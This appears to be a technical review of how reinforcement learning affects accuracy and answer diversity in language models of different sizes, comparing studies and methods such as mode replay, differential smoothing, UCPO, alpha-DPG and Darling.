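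Other work indicates how much scores can vary between single runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1, with the largest on small tests like AIME 2024. Averaging many answers greatly reduces this variation. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 answers per problem, and its AIME 2024 scores had a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points across seeds. That implies a standard deviation of about 4 to 7 points with one answer per problem, or 6 to 10 for the difference between two such scores. A change of 13 points would be unusual at the lower end of that range but not at the upper end, and it's the largest of six AIME comparisons.

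The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives better estimates of the starting scores for the same three models, with AIME results averaged over 64 answers per problem. The table combines both years of the competition, 60 problems in all.

| Model | Before training, one answer | After training, one answer | Expected before training, from the 64-answer averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 21 | 27 | 25.5 |
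| 4B | 37 | 40 | 41.8 |
| 8B | 46 | 42 | 43.0 |

The pattern almost disappears when the trained models are compared with these averages. By chance, the starting scores seem to have been low for the two smaller models and high for the 8B model. After training, the 1.7B model is 1.5 problems above its expected starting score, the 4B model is 1.8 below and the 8B model is 1.0 below. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also reports a score of 42 out of 60 for the untrained 4B model, from a separate test with eight answers per problem.

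This comparison is imperfect because Qwen's developers allowed up to 38,912 tokens per answer, while Deshpande and colleagues allowed 32,768, and the prompts may have differed. The lower limit could have reduced the small models' scores before and after training, but it would not explain why the untrained 8B model scored above its published average in both years.

On GPQA-Diamond, the published averages are 40.1% for the 1.7B model, 55.9% for the 4B and 62.0% for the 8B. The trained 1.7B model still clearly beats its published average, with 47.0%, while the trained 4B and 8B models fall slightly below theirs. The smallest model may therefore have improved somewhat at reasoning. The 4B model's apparent gains on the AIME competitions and GPQA-Diamond all disappear, so its results look more like the 8B model's than the 1.7B model's.

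### The proposed explanation

Deshpande and colleagues speculate that the difference comes from what each model can already solve. Association alone is enough for easy problems, so word-association training lets a small model solve some of them, and the model earns reward by solving them precisely. The 8B model can already solve those, so it searches more widely for answers to harder ones.

All the reward came from Codenames boards, so the "problems" in this account must be boards, not mathematics questions, and the idea could work for boards. Cui and colleagues showed that entropy falls when training reinforces answers that were already likely, and rises when it reinforces unlikely ones. If the 8B model gets every response right on most easy boards, DAPO discards those boards. The model would then learn mainly from hard boards, where its preferred answer is more often wrong and the rewarded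 answer is a less likely one. The smaller models would still be learning from easy boards, where their preferred answers are usually right.

Testing this would require each model's success rate on boards of each difficulty, but the paper reports no Codenames scores from before or after training. The token entropies are inconclusive, because they rose slightly in the 1.7B and 8B models but fell in the 4B model.

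As evidence, the paper cites the length of the 1.7B model's responses to the reasoning tests. After training, these were 1.42 times as long on average, but only 1.13 times as long on problems the model had newly solved, and shorter than before on AIME. Deshpande and colleagues interpret this as the model converging faster on problems that are probably easy.

But a newly solved problem is by definition one where a failed attempt was followed by a successful one. Failed attempts often run long, so we would expect a low ratio on these problems whatever the model had learned in training. AIME is also a poor source of easy problems, since the 1.7B model initially failed more than half of them. Shorter responses there might have reached an answer before the token limit more often. The paper reports no such test for the 4B or 8B model, so it can't show that the larger model behaves differently.

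### Missing controls

The researchers trained the models on only one task. Training the same three models on mathematics or logic puzzles with the same settings could have shown whether the pattern depends on word association. The researchers acknowledge that cost kept them from isolating the associative part, and that some of the effect may come from reinforcement learning in general or from the reasoning format. The training prompt asks for five labelled sections in that format, including one for reflection and one for corrections. Practice at checking its work could plausibly help a small model with mathematics.

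Each size also had only one training run, so an unusual run at 8B would look exactly like an effect of scale. The calculations above account for luck in testing but not in training. Studies differ on how much results vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the random seed and found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance. In *Beyond Alignment* (2026), however, runs with three seeds scored between 53.3% and 56.7% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem. These studies used other training methods, so only repeated Codenames runs would show how stable the Codenames results are.

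The models that Deshpande and colleagues call "base" had already been through extensive post-training, including distillation from larger models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, they were first trained on larger models' responses, then trained to match a 32B or 235B teacher's token probabilities on responses they generated themselves. In one comparison, this second step raised an 8B model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 74.4%, while reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint raised it to 67.6%. The 8B model in the Codenames experiment may therefore have had little room left to improve at mathematics, which is one of several alternative explanations for a difference between sizes.

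There seems to be no published replication or reply yet. The nearest later work is *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), which trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on games where players have hidden roles. The model's speeches became more formulaic, and its reuse of the same templates across games rose from 9% to 18%. This fits the narrowing that Deshpande and colleagues found at 4B, but it gives no evidence on whether an 8B model would avoid it.

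The social-games experiment also shows that results can depend heavily on when training stops. Between 180 and 240 updates, the model's win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% on the games it trained on, but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% on games it had not seen. Deshpande and colleagues tested each model only at 230 updates. Models of different sizes may learn the game at different speeds, so their three models could have been at different stages of a similar learning process.

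## Do other training runs show the same change with size?

Experiments on other tasks have not reproduced the reversal that Deshpande and colleagues reported for Codenames. In the closest comparison, reinforcement learning made correct solutions less varied on average in models with 0.5B, 1B and 3B parameters, and the smallest model lost the most variety.

### Correct solutions at 0.5B, 1B and 3B

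d'Aliberti and colleagues ran this comparison on ModeBench, which has five kinds of task.

| Task | What the model writes | What distinguishes two correct answers | Known modes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank points of a network, with no two linked points alike | The colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | A calculation that reaches a target number | The calculation, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
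| Python factors | A function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | The factors returned | 229 |
| MathIR | Steps from a menu that solve an equation | The equations along the way | 5 |
| PantryPlan | A choice among six foods that meets nutritional limits | The set of foods | 18 |

*Averages for the easiest of five difficulty levels.*

Qwen2.5-0.5B, Falcon3-1B and Qwen2.5-3B were trained on 384 problems from each task, with eight passes through the problems and 16 answers per problem. Every run was repeated with five random seeds, and each trained model then generated 32 answers to each of 128 new problems. The main algorithm was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

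The share of correct answers rose in all 15 combinations of model and task. Averaged over tasks, correct-mode diversity fell by about 99% in the 0.5B model and by 51–65% in the 1B and 3B models, with either Dr.GRPO or ordinary GRPO. That range covers both larger models, so it doesn't show whether the 3B model lost less than the 1B model. On the Python task, the 3B model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

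The smallest model lost the most diversity, which fits part of the Codenames result, but the larger models still lost at least half of theirs. Their smaller loss may not be due to size, because the three models also differed in other ways.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, also differed between the model sizes. It stayed constant for the 0.5B and 1B models. For the 3B model it peaked at half that value and then decayed, so its average was a little over a quarter of theirs. d'Aliberti and colleagues also trained the 0.5B model at a quarter of its usual rate. Its final diversity was 0.06 instead of 0.003 on graph colouring, and 0.08 instead of zero on PantryPlan. The model had started at 0.91 on PantryPlan, so the lower rate prevented very little of the loss.

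The problems were also easier for the larger models. ModeBench's harder levels could have corrected for this, because Level 3 is about as hard for a 3B model as Level 1 is for the 0.5B model. But the researchers trained the larger models only on Level 1. On two of the five tasks, the untrained 0.5B model gave too few correct answers to measure correct-mode diversity, so the averages for different sizes may cover different tasks.

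Some of the small model's starting diversity may have been guesswork. In PantryPlan, the answer is six digits, each 0 or 1, and on average about 18 of the 64 possible answers are right. Random digits would be right about 28% of the time and have a correct-mode diversity of around 0.9, almost exactly where the 0.5B model began. Training that replaces lucky guesses with one learned answer would look like a collapse in diversity. A user who wanted alternatives still loses valid answers, but losing guesses is different from forgetting several methods.

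### Runs at 7B

The largest ModeBench training runs used Qwen2.5-7B and an algorithm called MaxRL, which gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. On Countdown, the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose from 47% to 63%. Final correct-mode diversity was 0.001 on Countdown, 0.055 on graph colouring and 0.384 on PantryPlan. It is undefined on MathIR because the model stopped solving any problems there.

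These runs have no published starting values for diversity, but diversity can't have risen much if it ended at 0.001. Each task had only one run, and d'Aliberti and colleagues say the results don't establish a trend with size. The results do show that a model close in size to the 8B Codenames model can narrow almost completely under reinforcement learning.

### Frontier models on the same tasks

Seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, correctly answered 99% of the questions on ModeBench's first three levels. Their average correct-mode diversity was 0.232. The most diverse model under 2B parameters had a diversity of 0.570 but solved only 27% of its problems.

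More attempts recovered few of the missing solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered each problem 512 times, with 32 problems per task at each level. On Level 3, it gave an average of 1.7 different colourings per graph and 1.3 different results per Python problem, out of about 355 possible results for each Python problem.

Differences in training could explain the gap between frontier and small models. Size did not reliably predict correct-mode diversity among the open models that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested without further training. The prompt also affected diversity. Removing the MathIR prompt's advice on the order of operations raised the number of different solutions per eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol by almost 0.9.

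### Replaying solutions the model has already found

d'Aliberti and colleagues propose mode replay as a remedy. The first time a model finds a new solution mode for a training problem, the program stores that answer, up to 16 per problem. At each later update, it picks one problem's store and raises the probability of all the answers in it, with equal weight. Ordinary training on new samples continues alongside.

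The equal weights reverse the feedback that favours common solutions. Suppose again that every output has its own logit. If a store holds m answers, replay pushes the logit of answer i by

1/m − p_i,

where p_i is its probability. For three stored answers with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the pushes are −0.57, +0.25 and +0.31. The rarest answer gets the largest push, whereas under the ordinary reward it would get the smallest.

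| Model | Added to Dr.GRPO: pass@8 | Correct-mode diversity | Added to MaxRL: pass@8 | Correct-mode diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.337 | +0.294 | +0.307 | +0.300 |
| 1B | +0.442 | +0.271 | +0.133 | +0.049 |
| 3B | +0.279 | +0.134 | +0.154 | +0.088 |

*Changes compared with the same algorithm without replay.*

Accuracy and diversity improved at every size. To test whether the equal weights mattered, the researchers also replayed each mode in proportion to how often the model had found it. In the 0.5B model, equal weights produced 0.32 more additional solutions per eight answers than proportional weights, with no clear difference in accuracy.

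The extra solutions were useful in some tasks. When the researchers ruled out one option in a graph-colouring problem, four correct answers from the model trained with replay were 20 percentage points more likely to include one that still worked. On MathIR, the difference was only 0.1 points. Replay made the MathIR model much more accurate but left its diversity near 0.02, because replay can only preserve solutions the model has found. The Python gain also depends on the definition of a mode. Counting a factor and its partner (such as 3 and 6 for 18) as the same solution cut the gain on Level 3 from 0.42 solutions to zero.

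Replay even helped on ordinary mathematics problems, where the checker tests only the final answer and the store can hold just one solution per problem. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, Dr.GRPO lowered pass@32 from 87.5% to 76.7% without replay, but only to 85.0% with it. MaxRL, which gives more weight to rare successes, also reached 85.0% without replay, so that weighting may be enough when solution modes don't matter.

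### Problems gained and lost from 1B to 14B

Coverage results are available for a wider range of sizes. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR, problem by problem. A retained problem is one that both versions solve at least once. Only the trained version solves a gained problem, and only the starting version solves a lost one. The retention rate is

retained / (retained + lost).

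| Trained model | Retained | Gained | Lost | Retention rate | Net loss, as a share of problems solved before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 0.88 | 2.4% |
| ProRL v1, 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 0.94 | 5.0% |
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 0.93 | 5.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 0.98 | 1.0% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 0.97 | 2.2% |
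| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 0.99 | 0.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 0.99 | 0.3% |

*OLMo 2 was tested on mathematics only, the others on mathematics, science, code, language and factual questions.*

As on ModeBench, retention rose with size, but every model still lost more problems than it gained. The 1B model had the lowest retention but also gained the most problems, so its net loss was about half that of the 1.5B models.

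Differences in sampling explain some of this. The researchers gave the 1B model 256 attempts per problem, while the others had between 1,024 and 8,192. With fewer attempts, more problems change category by chance. If a model has a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem both before and after training, the problem will appear lost 23% of the time and gained another 23%. Comparing two sets of samples from the same model would show how much of the turnover is due to chance, but the study has no such control.

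High starting scores also make large models look better at retaining problems. If training cuts the chance of solving each problem to a tenth of what it was, a problem that the model solved half the time will still be solved at least once in thousands of attempts. A problem with a starting chance of 0.1% now has a chance of 0.01%, and even 8,192 attempts will find a solution only 56% of the time. Larger models have fewer problems with such low starting chances. Before training, the 14B DeepSeek model averaged 75% per attempt on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55% for the 1.5B one. The larger model would therefore lose fewer problems from the same reduction, though it also had few left to gain.

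The training recipes differed too. ProRL was a long GRPO run with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model, and other teams trained most of the other models on different data. Wu and colleagues show that the recipe can matter a lot. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways, with DAPO, the version of GRPO used for Codenames, and by imitating worked solutions. DAPO lost more problems than it gained on four of six benchmarks, while imitation did so on none. On the Minerva questions, DAPO was ahead with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but behind with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%).

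Training time had a similar effect. In a DAPO run on olympiad problems, a 1.5B model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 steps, and had gained 5 and lost 61 after 300. The net loss grew from 1.5% to 9.4% of the problems solved before training, a bigger change than any difference between model sizes in the table.

### Entropy from 1.5B to 32B

Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's token entropy rose while its answer entropy fell, but only the fall in answer entropy held at every size:

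| Trained model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| AceReason, 7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork, 7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
| AceReason, 14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 |
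| DAPO, 32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |

*Averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 responses per problem.*

Token entropy rose in the smallest and largest models and fell in the three between them, so its change showed no trend with size. Answer entropy fell most in the 32B model (62%), followed by the 1.5B model (49%), and these two models also had the largest gains in accuracy. We'd expect this if much of the fall came from replacing scattered wrong answers with the right one.

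### Setting the balance during pre-training

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, changed the balance before reinforcement learning began. They start from the fact that ordinary pre-training can itself be written as reinforcement learning on single tokens. The token that comes next in the training text earns a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and every other token earns zero. They replace this reward with

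(1/p)^((1 − p)^β).

Setting β to zero gives ordinary pre-training. A negative β increases the reward, so the model concentrates more probability on the token in the text, while a positive β reduces the reward and leaves a flatter distribution. For example, at p = 0.5, a β of −0.25 makes the update 14% stronger and a β of 0.5 makes it 18% weaker.

They also changed the reward for wrong tokens. One version gives a small reward to wrong tokens that are among the model's 100 most likely, to keep plausible alternatives available. Another penalises every wrong token outside that group.

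The team trained 1B and 4B models on 500 billion tokens with each setting, and did the same with three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These three had 5B, 10B and 20B parameters in total and used 0.3B, 0.5B and 1B per token. The table gives average scores on 19 benchmarks for the three smallest models.

| Setting | 1B | 4B | 5B mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
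| Favours precision, β = −0.25 | 31.41 | 43.11 | 39.69 |
| Ordinary pre-training | 31.55 | 42.62 | 39.12 |
| Favours diversity, β = 0.5 | 31.08 | 42.44 | 39.01 |
| Penalty on unlikely tokens | 31.16 | 42.48 | 38.59 |

*Diversity or Precision?* concludes that settings favouring precision help more as models grow. The final scores for one such setting, a β of −0.25, fit this conclusion, with the 1B model 0.14 points behind ordinary pre-training and the 4B model 0.49 points ahead. But three quarters of the way through pre-training, the 1B model was 1.06 points ahead and the 4B model 0.32 points behind. Because the direction changed between checkpoints, these results are weak evidence of an effect of size. Models trained with a penalty on unlikely tokens, which the paper also counts as favouring precision, scored lower than ordinary pre-training at all three sizes.

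The results after reinforcement learning are more convincing. The researchers trained the 4B, 10B and 20B models further, then applied GRPO without a KL penalty. In the 4B and 10B models, a β of −0.25 beat a β of 0.5 on average accuracy, majority voting and pass@64. The models that started with flatter distributions quickly lost entropy, and their responses became much shorter.

Unlike the Codenames experiment, the pre-training study tested which starting distribution helps reinforcement learning most, and the same distribution was best for both models. The study didn't measure how many different correct solutions remain.

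### PPO and GRPO on small models

In very small models, the direction of the change depended on the model family. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained three Pythia and two SmolLM2 models on children's stories, news and encyclopedia text. They used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward. The reward came from a model trained to tell ordinary text from text with missing, shuffled or mismatched parts.

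| Model | Average change in distinct-1 | Average change in distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M | −0.003 | −0.008 |
| Pythia, 160M | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| Pythia, 410M | −0.014 | −0.046 |
| SmolLM2, 135M | +0.022 | +0.033 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | +0.036 | +0.037 |

The largest Pythia model lost the most variety of wording, while the larger SmolLM2 model gained the most, so a study of only one family could find either trend, depending on the family. The measure compares wording across continuations of 200 different prompts, so it doesn't show whether repeated answers to one prompt became more alike.

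Haque and colleagues argue that PPO works in small models only if the starting model is already fluent and the reward is informative. They count a model as fluent if its perplexity is below 20, the level of uncertainty in choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. All five runs with clear gains in reward used models below that limit, but three other runs below it, all on news, showed no gain. The 70M model's perplexity was far above the limit and its reward barely changed, so its diversity may have held steady only because training had little effect.

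Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained 1.5B, 4B and 7B models from three families on grade-school mathematics, with two random seeds. Token entropy fell in all of them and stayed highest in the 1.5B model. With 16 answers per group, the average gains on the four largest mathematics tests were:

| Model | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@5 |
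|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 5.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 4B | 5.6 points | 5.7 points |
| 7B | 3.7 points | 1.4 points |

There is no steady trend with size, and five attempts are too few to show the loss of coverage that appears after hundreds of attempts. Size also predicted ability poorly. Before this training, the 1.5B model, which had learned from a much stronger reasoning model, solved 70.8% of MATH-500 problems on the first attempt, while the older 7B model solved 15.0%.

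### Which explanation for a size effect fits best?

Distillation might make small models lose variety more easily, since they start from a teacher's style. If so, a distilled model should lose more variety than an ordinary one of the same size. None of these studies makes that comparison, and the indirect evidence is against the idea. In the runs by Ghosh and colleagues, the 1.5B model that kept the highest entropy was the distilled one. In *The Invisible Leash?*, the 1.5B and 7B models and one of the 14B models all started from versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, yet their retention rates differed. All three Codenames models had also learned from larger models, so distillation alone can't explain why the 8B model behaved differently from the 4B one.

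Response length doesn't explain the loss of diversity any better, because Wu and colleagues found that answer entropy fell both when responses got longer and when they got shorter. The two 7B models started from the same model, and their answer entropies ended at 0.50 and 0.54 even though the first model's responses got shorter and the second's got longer. The ModeBench result is even harder to explain by length. ModeBench's training prompts ask for an answer with no reasoning, and a PantryPlan answer can be no longer than eight tokens, yet the 0.5B model's correct answers still collapsed to a single choice of foods per problem.

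A third possibility is that larger models keep more variety because they start with more. If so, a model with many correct solutions of similar probability should be slow to settle on one. The PantryPlan result contradicts this, since the 0.5B model's diversity fell from 0.91 to zero. So does the pre-training study, where models with flatter starting distributions lost entropy faster. A broad start can help if training keeps the model close to it. When d'Aliberti and colleagues added a strong KL penalty, the 0.5B model kept a diversity of 0.93 on PantryPlan and solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, it solved only 21% with the same penalty, compared with 82% with replay. Size also did not reliably predict diversity in ModeBench's untrained models, so a broad start would depend on the particular model rather than its size.

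Using the same training settings for every size could also create a false size effect. A learning rate that suits an 8B model might be wrong for a 1.7B one, and if so, tuning the settings for each size should shrink the difference. The ModeBench tests support this a little, because the 0.5B model kept slightly more diversity at a lower learning rate, but the effect was far too small to explain a 99% loss. The PPO runs used nearly identical settings throughout, and the two families still moved in opposite directions.

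How much room each model had left to improve could explain most of the results. A model that already solves most of its training problems gets less training signal from them, so it should change less. This fits the small net losses at 14B and the larger falls in answer entropy where accuracy rose most. It also fits the 7B ModeBench runs, where diversity stayed highest on PantryPlan, the task the model could already do best.

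Some models lost much of their diversity with little or no improvement at the task. The 7B model ended with almost no diversity on graph colouring even though it got worse at it. In the Olmo 3 models, Karouzos and colleagues found that diversity among correct solutions to grade-school problems nearly halved during reinforcement learning, while accuracy rose by only three points. Having less room to improve would also explain only why a larger model loses less diversity, not why the 8B Codenames model reportedly gained some.

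Researchers could test this explanation with ModeBench's existing levels by training the 0.5B model on Level 1, the 3B model on Level 3 and a 7B model on Level 4. Each model would start with about the same success rate, except on MathIR, where Level 4 missed its target. If room for improvement is the cause, the three models should lose similar amounts of diversity.

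## Can precision be raised without losing diversity?

Several training methods have raised both precision and at least one measure of diversity in models from 0.5B to 70B parameters. Most of these gains are relative to ordinary GRPO, which is a weak baseline because it often reduces diversity. Improving on the starting model in both respects is harder. Many of the methods also have an adjustable setting, and changing it may only trade one for the other.

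Mode replay, which keeps training a model on solutions it has already found, beat GRPO on both precision and diversity in models from 0.5B to 3B parameters. The methods below change the reward, the training target or the prompt.

### Different rewards for right and wrong answers

An ordinary entropy bonus rewards unlikely outputs whether they are right or wrong, so it brings errors back. Differential smoothing, the remedy in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, rewards unlikely outputs only when they are correct and penalises them when they are wrong. It changes the GRPO advantage A of an output y to

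A − γ₁ log π(y) if y is correct, and A + γ₂ log π(y) if y is wrong,

where π(y) is the probability that the model gave the whole output. The logarithm is negative, so a correct output gains more the rarer it is. With γ₁ = 0.03, the value for the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, a correct output with a log-probability of −20 gains 0.6 and one at −40 gains 1.2.

The three-solution example shows why the distinction matters. The table gives the ideal result of training with a KL penalty of β = 0.5. The last two rows also include a bonus of −0.25 log p, where p is the starting probability.

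| Reward | Accuracy | Correct-mode diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| With a bonus for every unlikely output | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| With a bonus for unlikely correct outputs only | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The last row makes its model look slightly better than it should, because that model has also moved further from its starting point. The researchers' theorem allows a fairer comparison. It states that for any bonus on all outputs, some version of differential smoothing does at least as well on both measures while staying equally close to the starting model. (The printed inequality for diversity is reversed under their own definition, presumably by mistake.) The two methods can tie, as they do in the example, where the ten wrong answers are equally likely and both methods can therefore reach exactly the same distributions.

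The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. On Countdown, with a 3B model, differential smoothing beat GRPO by about 4% at every k. On five mathematics benchmarks, with models from 1.5B to 8B, it added 0.2 to 2.9 points to pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points to pass@64. (A summary on the conference page for *Differential Smoothing* mentions gains of up to 11.4%.) One comparison also includes the starting model:

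| Attempts per problem | GRPO, change from start | Differential smoothing, change from start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

Differential smoothing scored above the starting model at both ends of this range, whereas GRPO had lost coverage by 8,192 attempts. But differential smoothing scored slightly below GRPO from 16 to 128 attempts, so the claim that it does better at every k is too strong. These results also use pass@k, which does not measure whether the model kept several ways of solving one problem.

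The same researchers found that an ordinary entropy bonus works better on tasks with more solutions. It lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which had an average of 1.5 correct solutions, and by 6.0% on mathematics, which had 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 1.0% on an easier version of Countdown with 6.5 solutions and by 3.4% on the full version with 15.7. Four tasks are not many, but the pattern makes sense because extra variety helps little when a problem has only one solution.

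### An even spread over correct answers

Differential smoothing favours rare correct answers without fixing how the probability should end up. Lochab and colleagues do fix it. In Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the goal is to give every correct output the same probability. The objective is

log Z − τ × KL(u ‖ q),

where Z is the model's accuracy on the problem, q is its distribution over correct outputs and u is the even distribution over them. When τ is zero, only accuracy counts. For any τ above zero, they prove that the even distribution, with no probability on errors, is the only optimum.

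In practice UCPO takes the total advantage that GRPO would give to the n correct answers in a group and divides it unequally. Answer i receives

n × A × [(1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pⱼ)].

With τ = 0.5, this multiplies the usual advantage A by 0.67, 0.83 and 1.50 for correct answers with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The three advantages still add up to 3A.

These weights work less well on long texts. Two solutions of several hundred tokens can easily differ by 10 in log-probability, which makes one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Taken literally, the formula would then give nearly all the redistributed advantage to the least likely answer in the group. An even spread over texts is also different from an even spread over methods, because a method that can be worded in more ways gets a larger share. The paper's theory treats each "solution" as a whole reasoning strategy, but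 the algorithm uses the probabilities of individual texts.

UCPO still did rather well on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Average pass@1: GRPO → UCPO | Average pass@64: GRPO → UCPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 41.8% → 39.7% | 74.8% → 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 47.4% → 47.6% | 79.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 34.1% → 33.9% | 68.4% → 73.2% |

The 1.5B model lost two points of precision and gained three and a half points of coverage, while the 7B model gained coverage with almost no loss of precision. Model size could explain the difference, but the comparison includes only one small model.

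Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of mathematical expressions in each correct answer that appear in no other correct answer. The average was 0.182 for GRPO, 0.215 for UCPO and 0.154 for GRPO with an entropy bonus. This measures diversity among correct answers more directly than pass@k does, though rewriting an equation in a trivially different form would probably raise it too. They give no figure for the starting models, so UCPO may still have lost some variety, though less than GRPO did.

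### Changing how training measures distance from the target

Kruszewski and colleagues aim for the filtered distribution, which keeps the correct outputs in their original proportions rather than spreading probability evenly across them. They think reinforcement learning already optimizes for roughly this distribution but loses diversity because of how it measures distance from the target.

There are two ways to compute a KL divergence between a model and a target. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it punishes the model heavily for writing something the target excludes and only lightly for never writing one of the correct solutions. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it punishes omissions heavily and tolerates some errors. The α-divergences are a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. (This α has nothing to do with the exponent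 used for sharpening.)

The method, α-DPG, gives each output the reward

(p(y)/π(y))^(1 − α) − 1,

where p(y) is its probability under the target and π(y) its current probability. The researchers cap the reward at 10 to keep training stable. A wrong answer has p(y) = 0 and gets −1. Suppose that training has narrowed the three-solution example until the correct solutions have probabilities 0.81, 0.072 and 0.018, while the target gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

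| α | Reward for first solution | Second | Third | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.26 | 3.17 | 4.56 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.20 | 1.92 | 2.62 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1 |

At low α, the neglected solutions get large rewards and the dominant one gets a slightly negative reward. At α = 0.999, the reward is nearly the same as the usual right-or-wrong reward.

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence is the sum of a penalty for errors and a penalty for distorting the proportions of correct outputs. In this example, at α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.21 for errors and 0.25 for distortion. At α = 0.99, the penalties are 10.0 and 0.21, so distortion adds little to the divergence.

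The method was tested on one 7B model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The model made 256 attempts at each of 200 unseen theorems. A tactic is a command that carries out one step of a proof, and a premise is an existing theorem that the proof relies on.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Entropy of tactics | Entropy of premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 | 4.14 |
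| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 | 2.60 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.1% | 88.5% | 2.65 | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 2.34 | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 | 2.54 |

With α = 0.25, the model beat its starting point on both precision and coverage, although the gain in coverage was only four theorems. Raising α further mostly increased precision and reduced coverage. α = 0.96 seems to be an exception, with 69.7% precision and 86.0% coverage (pass@256), but the settings on either side of it reached only 84.5% and 81.5% coverage, so luck probably helped.

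Both entropies, however, were lower than the starting model's at every α. They cover all 256 attempts, including failed proofs, so some of the drop may come from losing errors rather than valid proofs. But this experiment doesn't establish that the model kept all its ways of proving a theorem.

It is also unclear why the choice of divergence matters, because a model that could represent the target exactly and trained for long enough would reach it with any α between 0 and 1. Kruszewski and colleagues say the difference could come from limits on what the model can represent or from the path training takes, and suggest raising α gradually during training to find out.

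### Multiplying quality by diversity

The three methods above need a way to check whether an answer is correct. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Darling, a method that also works for writing. It rewards each answer with the product of its quality and its diversity. Diversity is the share of the other answers in the group that a trained classifier labels as different in meaning. Quality in mathematics is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while for open-ended requests it is a score from a reward model trained on preferences.

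Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem correctly in all eight attempts, using one approach six times and another twice. GRPO gets no training signal from this group because the rewards are all equal. Darling gives the six common solutions a reward of 2/7 each and the two rarer ones 6/7 each, so the update moves probability from the first approach to the second. It gives wrong answers a reward of zero, however unusual they are.

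However, the classifier compares each correct answer with its whole group, including the wrong answers. A single correct answer among seven different wrong ones therefore gets the full reward, while correct answers to easy problems usually get less. Some of Darling's effect in mathematics may come from this extra weight on hard problems.

For open-ended requests, the researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. Quality in the table is the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4o judging the responses. Diversity is the number of distinct answers out of ten on *NoveltyBench*.

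| Model | Quality: start, GRPO, Darling | Distinct answers: start, GRPO, Darling |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.9%, 48.7%, 55.2% | 5.28, 2.08, 5.49 |
| 70B | 44.6%, 73.3%, 80.4% | 2.95, 2.31, 4.26 |

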